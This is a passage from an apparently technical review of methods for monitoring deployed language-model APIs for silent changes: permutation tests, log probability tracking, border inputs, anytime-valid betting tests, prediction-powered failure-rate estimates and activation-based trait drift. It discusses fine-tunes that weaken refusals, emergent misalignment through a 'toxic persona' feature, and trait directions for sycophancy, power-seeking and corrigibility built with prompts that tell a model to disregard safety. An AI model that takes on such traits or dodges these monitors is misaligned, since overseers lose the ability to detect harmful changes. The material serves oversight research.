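The statistic compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose the pharmacy's old model answers a delivery question with "It ships today" and "It ships tomorrow", and the new one with "It leaves today" and "It leaves tomorrow". If each word is a token, the two answers from the same version match at two positions, and answers from different versions match at 1.5 on average. The statistic is then 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

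The tester can use a permutation test to judge whether 1 is large. They pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups many times and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Four answers are far too few, because there are only three ways to split them into pairs and the p-value can't fall below a third.

The Hamming similarity is quick to compute, but it can miss differences. Suppose one version answers a dosage question with "one daily" or "two weekly", equally often, and another with "one weekly" or "two daily", equally often. Each word appears at each position as often in one version as in the other, so the measured distance between the versions is zero, although the doses are different. Other similarity functions can detect every difference in principle, but they need many more samples.

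In simulations, the method did well at detecting the kinds of change that providers make to save money. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, in five languages, for 50 tokens each. With ten samples per prompt and α = 0.05, the median detection rate was 77.4% across models that were quantized or watermarked (changed so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern identifying it as machine-written). The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data (42 steps), even when the models were trained on computer code and tested on Wikipedia snippets. This result is consistent with the earlier explanation of why training on one task shifts outputs on others.

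The team then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each being one provider's service for one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced different distributions from the weights Meta had published. To avoid flagging providers for ordinary 16-bit precision, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit version. Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test, and Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

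### Why an unchanged model gives varying numbers

A test on sampled text needs hundreds of answers because each one gives little information about the probabilities behind it. Log probabilities give more. If a served model always computed the same log probabilities for the same prompts, the pharmacy could store a single list of them and raise an alarm when any digit changed.

In practice, the log probabilities vary between identical requests. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The temperature setting doesn't cause this variation, because it affects only how the system picks a token from the probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent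 the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average.

OpenAI has partly revealed this variation through the system fingerprint, a code it returned with each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name had between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under its name. The codes varied this much even for dated versions, which researchers and auditors widely treat as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that so much variation can defeat tests that treat outputs as a direct proxy for the model. The codes alone don't establish this, since two configurations may produce practically the same outputs.

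### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues' method treats each log probability as a noisy measurement and compares averages. The monitor sends a single letter, asks for a single token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which providers return between 5 and 20. It repeats this several times for the baseline and several times later. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The score is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

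S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. Here is an example with three tokens and four replies on each side:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −2.90 | −2.60 | 0.30 |

So S = 0.50 / 3 ≈ 0.17. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 55%. Whether this is a real change depends on how much the replies vary. If every value lies within 0.02 of its group's average, any shuffle that mixes old and new replies brings the two averages much closer together. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four, and only the true division and its mirror image give a score as high as 0.17. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is low enough for an alarm at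 α = 0.05. If the values normally varied by 0.5 between identical requests, many shuffles might reach 0.17 and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such methods can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, some by ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA on 1 to 512 examples, and others by deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. The training examples were real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what such models already write and so should change the outputs only slightly. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods, using ten samples per prompt on each side of a comparison. They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a random comparison of the original with an altered model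 gets a higher score than a random comparison of the original with itself. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Prompts | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions from MMLU | 100 | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

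The intervals for the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1's rates and, judging by the token counts, one pass through the prompts per hour. Collecting ten samples would then take ten hours, and running a fresh ten-sample test every hour would cost ten times as much. Log probability tracking was also far more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half. Longer prompts improved the AUROC by only about 0.01.

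All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. On the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and after 256 steps the difference was still 250-fold. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions in which LoRA can move the weights. The learning rate probably contributed, because they used 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of fine-tuning, and practitioners commonly use rates at least a hundred times higher with LoRA. A company's LoRA update might therefore be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

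### The survey of 189 endpoints

The low price let the team monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They had no way to know when a model had really changed, so they used a strict rule. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this rule, they would not have reported the change in the three-token example, where S was 0.17.

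They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, though most of the endpoints served such models. At least one change was probably trivial, because the tokens' labels had changed but their probabilities had not. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore good evidence that outputs shifted, but not that anyone altered a model's weights.

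The survey also casts some doubt on the idea that constant reconfiguration makes outputs useless as evidence. It found no changes on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different fingerprints in two months. The two studies cover different periods, and the survey's rule did not count small shifts, but much of the reconfiguration behind those fingerprints seems to have little effect on what users receive.

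### Border inputs

Log probability tracking works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable.

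A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a gap of g between their scores and a temperature of T, the probability of the leading token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose a small change in the weights widens the gap by 0.05. The effect depends on how close the tokens were to begin with:

| Gap between the scores | p at T = 1 | p at T = 0.01 |
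|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 (a clear winner) | 88.1% | almost 100% |
| 2.05 | 88.6% | almost 100% |

At low temperature, the same small change turns a coin toss into a near certainty but makes no visible difference where there was already a clear winner. The paper proves this in general. For two tokens, its measure of how detectable a change is reduces to

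SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / T²

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and d is the rate at which the weight change moves the gap. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. With a clear winner, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² and the signal disappears.

Limited numerical precision creates many exact ties between tokens, which should otherwise be extremely rare, and variation between batches then changes which token the model outputs. This makes border inputs easy to find. The monitor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three tries reveal an exact tie between two tokens with a probability of 75%. The monitor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline.

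In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample and never in the other. This rule is too strict when there are few samples. Three replies to a tied prompt will all agree a quarter of the time, so with five prompts and three replies to each, the rule would raise a false alarm in about three of every four checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the total variation distance over the five prompts and set a threshold on the result.

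On an extended TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.2 a year, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. That cost covers all fifteen requests every hour, so the comparable cost of log probability tracking is about $1.40 rather than $0.14. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers found border inputs on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts each, and on 78% when they used more prompts and allowed for models that reason before answering.

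They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. That is a much bigger change than one training step, so the evidence that the method can detect subtle changes still comes mainly from the laboratory.

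### What an alarm is good for

Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its model, announces the new version and tests it against the old baseline. Since P no longer equals Q, a sensitive test should raise an alarm whether the new model gives better delivery advice or helps customers forge prescriptions. The pharmacy learns only that the model has changed, which it already knew. The size of the score doesn't help much either. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding benchmark. Some pairs had a large distance only because they failed in different ways.

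An alarm may also have a harmless cause when nobody has changed the weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the embeddings of answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of a Kimi-K2 model on another provider's service had raised an alarm, while checks on the service of the model's developer, Moonshot, had raised none.

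The newest methods have the same limit. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test resellers of model access with simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number from a list. An audit takes 250 requests, costs less than five cents and detects most substitutions of one model for another. But an honest reseller can also fail because of changes to the system prompt or sampling settings, and the researchers acknowledge that the test alone can't identify the cause of a failure.

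Defenders of these tests accept most of this. Chauvin and colleagues write that their method doesn't separate infrastructure changes from model updates. But they say it is meant to catch unannounced changes, such as the altered system prompts that reached users of xAI's Grok in 2025, and that an alarm should trigger a more thorough and expensive investigation. After a declared fine-tune, the pharmacy can record a new baseline and watch for later changes. It can also compare the API's outputs with those from its own copy of the fine-tuned weights to check that its hosting company is serving the right ones.

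This works well as long as alarms are rare. At the survey's rate of about one per endpoint per year, the pharmacy could easily run a full set of safety tests after each alarm. On an endpoint where nearly every check raises an alarm, it would be running those tests constantly. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alarms but miss smaller changes, and even small changes in the weights can be harmful. LoRA was the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect on TinyChange, yet in Guo and colleagues' experiments it still weakened refusals when the training set was large enough. The full tests therefore also need to run on a schedule that doesn't depend on alarms.

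Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A provider that alters a system prompt, safety filter or other component would log the change publicly within a fixed period. If the outputs drifted beyond a threshold on a large set of prompts, the provider would also update the model's documentation. Only a marked change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. To set real ones, someone must decide how much change is acceptable, which is also necessary for a test with a built-in tolerance but not for a test of P = Q.

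## The view that only harmful change beyond a tolerance matters

Companies fine-tune a model to change it, so change alone is no cause for alarm. On this view, a monitor should score the behaviours the operator cares about, such as giving wrong dosages, and raise an alarm only when the scores move by more than a stated amount. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) makes a similar case for predictive models in general, arguing that a deployment policy may accept shifts up to some limit and require evidence only of shifts beyond it. The paper proves its guarantee only for normally distributed outcomes whose average moves while their spread stays the same, which leaves out changes in the tail of the distribution, where rare and serious failures usually lie.

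Richter and colleagues designed a more general test for language models with two kinds of user in mind. A developer who keeps fine-tuning a model wants to know about drastic changes in areas the training was not supposed to affect. A regulator who has certified a model, and can reach it only through an API, may want to allow very little or no change.

### Behaviour functions and the tolerance

The test compares scores between 0 and 1 from a scoring function B(x, y), also called a behaviour function. The score can be a toxicity rating or the quality of a translation, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. Let P now stand for the distribution of scores from the baseline model, and P′ for the distribution from the current one. The hypotheses are

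H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε
H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

where D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. Setting ε = 0 brings back the demand for no change at all, but only for the behaviour that B measures. The distance is

D(P, P′) = maximum over φ of [average φ(b) − average φ(b′)]

Here b and b′ are scores from the old and new models, and φ is a small neural network that turns a score into a number between −q and q, for some q below ½. With pass-or-fail scores, this equals 2q times the change in the failure rate. If q is just under ½, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows a change of about one percentage point.

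The distance treats improvement and deterioration alike, so a model that becomes less toxic can also set off the alarm. An operator who wants alerts only for harmful changes can restrict φ to functions that fall as the failure score rises, as in the example below.

### The betting test

The test works like a series of bets. The pharmacy starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets, prompt after prompt, that the scores of the two versions differ. If the wealth grows large, the difference probably exceeds the tolerance. Each round has five steps:

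1. Send the same prompt to both versions and score the answers, which gives b and b′.
2. Compute the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where φ is the current bet.
3. Multiply the wealth W by S.
4. If W has reached 1/α, raise an alarm and stop. For α = 0.05, this means a wealth of 20.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far, choosing the bet that would have made the wealth grow fastest, and move on to the next prompt.

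The pharmacy fixes φ before it sees the new scores, because a bettor who knew the result in advance could always win.

Suppose the failure rate has risen from 2% to 8%, and φ has settled at φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = −0.4. If the two versions fail independently of each other and ε = 0, each prompt has four possible results:

| Old version | New version | Probability | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
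| Acceptable | Acceptable | 90.16% | 1 |
| Acceptable | Failure | 7.84% | 1.4 |
| Failure | Acceptable | 1.84% | 0.6 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.16% | 1 |

Since the wealth multiplies, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

0.0784 ln 1.4 + 0.0184 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0264 − 0.0094 = 0.017 per prompt

The alarm needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0 / 0.017 ≈ 176 prompts. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from the growth at every prompt, which leaves 0.007 and raises the wait to roughly 430 prompts. Individual runs will vary around these figures. The alarm comes sooner if the same prompts tend to defeat both versions, because then fewer bets lose. If every prompt that defeats the old version also defeats the new one, the wait without a tolerance falls from 176 to about 150 prompts.

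Dividing by exp(ε) is what protects tolerated changes from false alarms. If the distance is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The wealth then has no tendency to grow on average, whatever φ the network learns. Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

P(W reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

To see why, imagine a bettor who starts with 1 and plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavourable at every step. The 5% limit covers all times at once, so the pharmacy can check after every prompt and stop whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

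Ordinary tests don't have this property, because every new look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues repeated a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on unchanged models each time a new batch of scores arrived. For two of the three models, it raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%). The betting test raised a false alarm in one of 24 runs (4.2%) for one model and in none for the other two. These counts are small, so the proof is much better evidence than the experiment.

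The tolerance also makes the test less sensitive than the hypotheses suggest. In the pharmacy example, the distance is nearly 0.06, about twice a tolerance of ε = 0.03. But even the best possible bet, with a gap of 0.62 between φ(0) and φ(1), gives a growth of only 0.020 per prompt before the tolerance is subtracted. Subtracting it makes the growth negative, so the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never raise an alarm. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change larger than ε, but only if φ learns to make the wealth grow, which no φ can do here. To detect a rise from 2% to 8%, the pharmacy would have to set ε below about 0.02.

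### Experiments on toxicity and translation

To test the method without a tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each model. They had the models continue a set of prompts and scored the text with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. With up to 2,000 prompts and α = 0.05, the test detected even the Llama3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They repeated this null test on the ten Llama3 checkpoints. The test raised no false alarms for nine of them and raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8%) for the other.

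For the tests with a tolerance, the researchers derived ε from changes they considered harmless. Running Llama3-8B with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. They then tested five versions of the model fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or rewriting questions. With ε = 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five in every run. One version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, had become more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

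Detection rates fell as ε approached each model's true distance, as expected from the arithmetic above. For one model, three of 24 runs raised false alarms at two of the tolerance values. A test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence against the guarantee.

The translation experiment used the same approach. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama3-8B's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. The corresponding distance, 0.0072, became the tolerance. The test compared Llama3-8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 samples.

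With larger models, choosing ε the same way made the test miss a substantial change. Worked examples helped Llama3-70B much more, raising its score from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a tolerance of 0.0604. With that tolerance, the test detected no difference in up to 600 samples between Llama3-70B without examples and Aya-23-35B, even though Aya-23-35B's score of 0.123 was more than half as high again. Because the distance measures change in either direction, the test would presumably have missed a loss of the same size too. A variant gives a sensible tolerance only if the operator would accept its effect on the behaviour being tested. The estimated distance also tends to grow with the number of samples used to train φ, so an ε estimated from a large dataset may be too large for a short test.

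The behaviour function doesn't have to be exact. When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rates. Scores that are consistently too low also do little damage, because φ can learn to adjust for them. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to score behaviours such as deception from a prompt and its answer.

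### Estimating live failure rates from few human labels

The betting test requires both versions, or at least stored scores from the old one. On live traffic, the pharmacy may only want to know whether its failure rate has risen above the baseline rate plus a tolerance. Human reviewers can grade conversations well, but they can read only a small share of them. A judge model can grade them all, but its errors may make the failure rate look higher or lower than it is.

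A method known as prediction-powered inference combines the two. The judge grades everything, humans label a random subsample, and the disagreements in the subsample correct the judge's overall figure:

estimated failure rate = η × J + (H − η × J′)

J is the judge's failure rate on the conversations without human labels. H and J′ are the human and judge failure rates on the labelled subsample, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge marks 9% of 1,000 unlabelled conversations as failures. In another 100 labelled conversations, humans mark five as failures and the judge marks eight. With η = 1, the estimate is 9% + 5% − 8% = 6%.

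The judge's two terms cancel on average, so even a bad judge doesn't bias the estimate. This holds only if the humans label a random sample. If they mostly read conversations that led to complaints, their corrections won't apply to the rest.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. If the true failure rate is 6%, and the judge catches five in six failures but marks 9% of all conversations as failures, the standard error with η = 1 is about 2.4 points, the same as with the 100 human labels alone. With η = ½ it falls to 1.9 points, which would take about 64 more human labels to reach without the judge.

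Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built a monitor on this estimate. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper bound on the baseline failure rate and Lₜ is a lower bound on the average failure rate from the start of monitoring to time t. The lower bound is anytime-valid, so the operator can look at it after every batch. The monitor also adjusts η as it goes, using only past data. Unlike the distance in the betting test, this rule responds only to deterioration.

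Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered exam and common-sense questions. Each step supplied one human label and 15 labels from another model. From step 200 they mixed in questions that were too hard for the monitored model, and its average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used human labels alone. It therefore needed about 30 fewer human labels, a useful but modest reduction, and both alarms came more than 200 steps late. The average time to alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with GPT-4.1. These runs allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter false alarm limit would have delayed the alarms further. The failures also came from harder questions rather than a change in the model, so after a fine-tune an operator would still have to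 work out whether the questions or the model had changed.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, applied the same correction to a betting test. If r is the highest acceptable failure rate, each conversation multiplies the wealth by

e(y) = 1 + λ(y − r)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. For most conversations, the monitor uses the judge's verdict ỹ in place of y. Humans review a random share π of them, and for those the factor becomes

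e(ỹ) + [e(y) − e(ỹ)] / π

Dividing by π gives the factor the right average by making each reviewed conversation also represent unreviewed ones. But when only a small share of conversations is reviewed, a correction can be very large, so the bets must be small to keep the wealth from becoming negative. With r = 3% and a tenth of conversations reviewed, λ can't exceed about 0.11. If the true failure rate were 8%, the ideal λ without this limit would be about 1.7. Even with a perfect judge, the alarm would take about 590 conversations and 59 human labels. Using only human labels would take about 100 conversations, all labelled.

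Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts forest types from map data, with true labels for about 0.5% of cases. After they corrupted the data, the method raised an alarm much earlier than a version that used only those labels. A version that treated the predicted labels as correct raised its alarm earlier still, before the error rate had passed the limit. An operator who relied on a judge model without human checks would risk the same kind of false alarm. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the predictions differently and reports a similar gain over labelled data alone on the same dataset.

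*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates repeated checks in a setting closer to the pharmacy's. Each week a judge graded 100 conversations and humans labelled 20 of them. The true rate of made-up answers was 28%, and the alarm threshold was 30%. Over 50 weeks without drift, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor, set to a confidence level of 70%, gave none. In a second simulation, the true rate climbed from week 16 and passed 30% in week 18, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate had reached about 55%.

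Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period. If the pharmacy's rate has been 2% for 100 days and a fine-tune raises it to 8%, the average takes 20 days to reach 3%, even without allowing for uncertainty. Restarting the average at each release avoids this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### A global drift score compared with monitors for missed harm

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared a general drift score with monitors for specific harms. Their system monitors a small classifier that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The global monitor measures how much the text of new comments differs from that of older ones, using the Jensen-Shannon distance between counts of short character sequences. Other monitors track attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, and missed harm, meaning toxic comments that the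 classifier labels as non-toxic. Each monitor has its own threshold, and any of them can trigger retraining.

The researchers ran two tests. In one, they trained the classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on a different set of comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. Some of the results:

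| Monitor | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text drift | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Change in share of identity attacks | 0.005 | +0.033 (alarm) | no data |
| Change in classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Change in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

The global monitor raised no alert either time, even though missed harm on DynaHate rose by 13 percentage points. A broad score can miss such a change because it gives no extra weight to the comments that matter for safety.

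How much this proves depends on the thresholds, which the researchers describe as operating choices. A global threshold of 0.25 would have raised an alarm on DynaHate. The Civil Comments result is further from its threshold, but the paper reports no null test, so it is hard to tell whether 0.078 is a large distance for two batches of comments from the same period. The count of missed harm can also rise because the new sample contains more toxic comments, even if the classifier misses the same proportion of them.

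Xin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 800 examples, chosen mostly from the kinds of comment it tended to get wrong. On Civil Comments, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after training on 800 random, balanced examples. But they also report that the randomly trained version missed fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments. These results can't both be true on the same test set, so the comparison between the two kinds of retraining is uncertain.

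DriftGuard monitors a classifier whose inputs change, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. The same problem can still arise with a language model, because a collapse in refusals of harmful requests barely changes an average over ordinary traffic. Measuring missed harm is harder than measuring text drift because it requires correct labels, which the experiments had from the start. For live use, the researchers suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models. Human labels on a random subsample could also work.

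### Behaviours that nobody chose to watch

A fine-tune on delivery questions might make the pharmacy's assistant more willing to help with forged prescriptions, and a monitor that counts only wrong dosages would miss this. The objection is serious because fine-tuning often changes behaviour unrelated to the training data. Defenders of monitoring only chosen behaviours can reply that adding more of them takes fairly little extra effort. Richter and colleagues' test can take several scores at once if the operator sets a single tolerance for all of them. For separate tolerances, they suggest running several tests in parallel with a stricter α.

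Another option is to divide the initial wealth among the bets. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that a weighted sum of valid wealth processes is itself valid, so several monitors with different tolerances can share one alarm. If the pharmacy splits its wealth equally among ten behaviours and only one of them drifts, the wealth on that one must grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold. In the example with ε = 0, this raises the wait from about 176 prompts to 310. A hundred behaviours would raise it only to about 450, because the wait grows with the logarithm of their number. The prompts must still bring out each behaviour, since even a hundred scoring functions won't detect help with forgery if no prompt asks for it.

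Even a well-chosen score can stop reflecting what the operator cares about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a system that starts getting good test scores without matching results for users. Checking real outcomes at a rate of 40% detected the problem in 96% of runs. A monitor that used only data from the system's A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, detected it in 1.7%. These results come from a simulation with known parameters, but they are a good reason to keep some human review of live conversations. Reviewers can also notice faults that nobody thought to score.

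The operator can also check for any change at all, but only in outputs that the fine-tune should have left unchanged. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that a developer declare the scope of an update and then certify that outputs outside it rarely change. No one has to label the answers as good or bad. If more than 2% of out-of-scope outputs had changed, a random sample of 149 would have less than a 5% chance of showing no changes. If the auditor checks continuously, the required sample rises to 172 with a tolerance fixed in advance, and to 451 under the paper's more general method. Certifying an update that changes 1% of out-of-scope outputs, half the 2% tolerance, required a median sample of 2,340 in simulation.

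For the pharmacy, the scope would be delivery questions, and a reviewer would check every changed answer on another topic. The pharmacy would have to compare something more stable than the exact text, such as whether the model refused, and would again miss some changes. The 2% tolerance would also allow a change that affects one request in 1,000, and those requests could include every request for a forged prescription.

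## The view that the model's internal state should be watched

A monitor that scores answers depends on the prompts it uses, and the answers vary from run to run and cost money to generate and judge. Some researchers therefore want to measure drift in the numbers a model computes to produce an answer. A monitor can read these after a single pass through a prompt, before the model starts writing, and they vary little between identical requests. They may also change before the answers do, which would give the operator time to stop a bad fine-tune.

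### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries, so it marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Projecting the point onto the direction (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results) gives a single number that shows how far the activations lie along that direction. Many broad traits, such as a tendency to refuse, seem to correspond roughly to such directions.

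In 2025 Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this idea to define persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model answers questions while instructed to show the trait, then while instructed to suppress it. The persona vector is the average activation in the first case minus the average in the second. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the team found vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and that these predicted the personality shifts produced by narrow fine-tuning. The directions also help cause the unwanted behaviour, since adding such a vector to the activations brings the behaviour out and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour.

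*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible reason why a narrow fine-tune would move a model along such directions. It compares GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment, which they called "toxic persona", responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. This could also explain why fine-tuning on insecure code did little harm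 when the users in the examples asked for it for educational purposes, since a helpful character would supply it too.

### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that follows seven traits during training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. One harmlessness prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite tells the model to disregard safety and ethics. Combining each prompt with 30 questions gives 150 lists of activations on each side, all from the same layer and the last token of the input. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

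d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

The directions come from the original model and stay fixed. Every ten training steps, the researchers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and run 115 prompts through it. The prompts range from coding and travel to loneliness and business ethics, and none of them mentions the traits. If h̄ is the average activation at the checkpoint and h̄₀ the average for the original model, the drift along a trait is

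Δ = (h̄ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

Dividing by the length of h̄₀ makes models comparable, because some have activations about 80 times larger than others. The seven values form the drift vector.

Here is a small version with two traits and activations of only two numbers. Suppose the average activation is (9, 5) under the harmless prompts and (5, 5) under their opposites. The difference is (4, 0), so the harmlessness direction is (1, 0). For honesty the averages are (8, 7) and (5, 3), which gives a difference of (3, 4), a length of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). On the neutral prompts the original model averages (8, 6), which has a length of 10, and a checkpoint averages (6, 5.5):

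| | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6 |
| Checkpoint | 6.0 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 8.0 |
| Change | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Drift (change divided by 10) | −0.20 | −0.16 |

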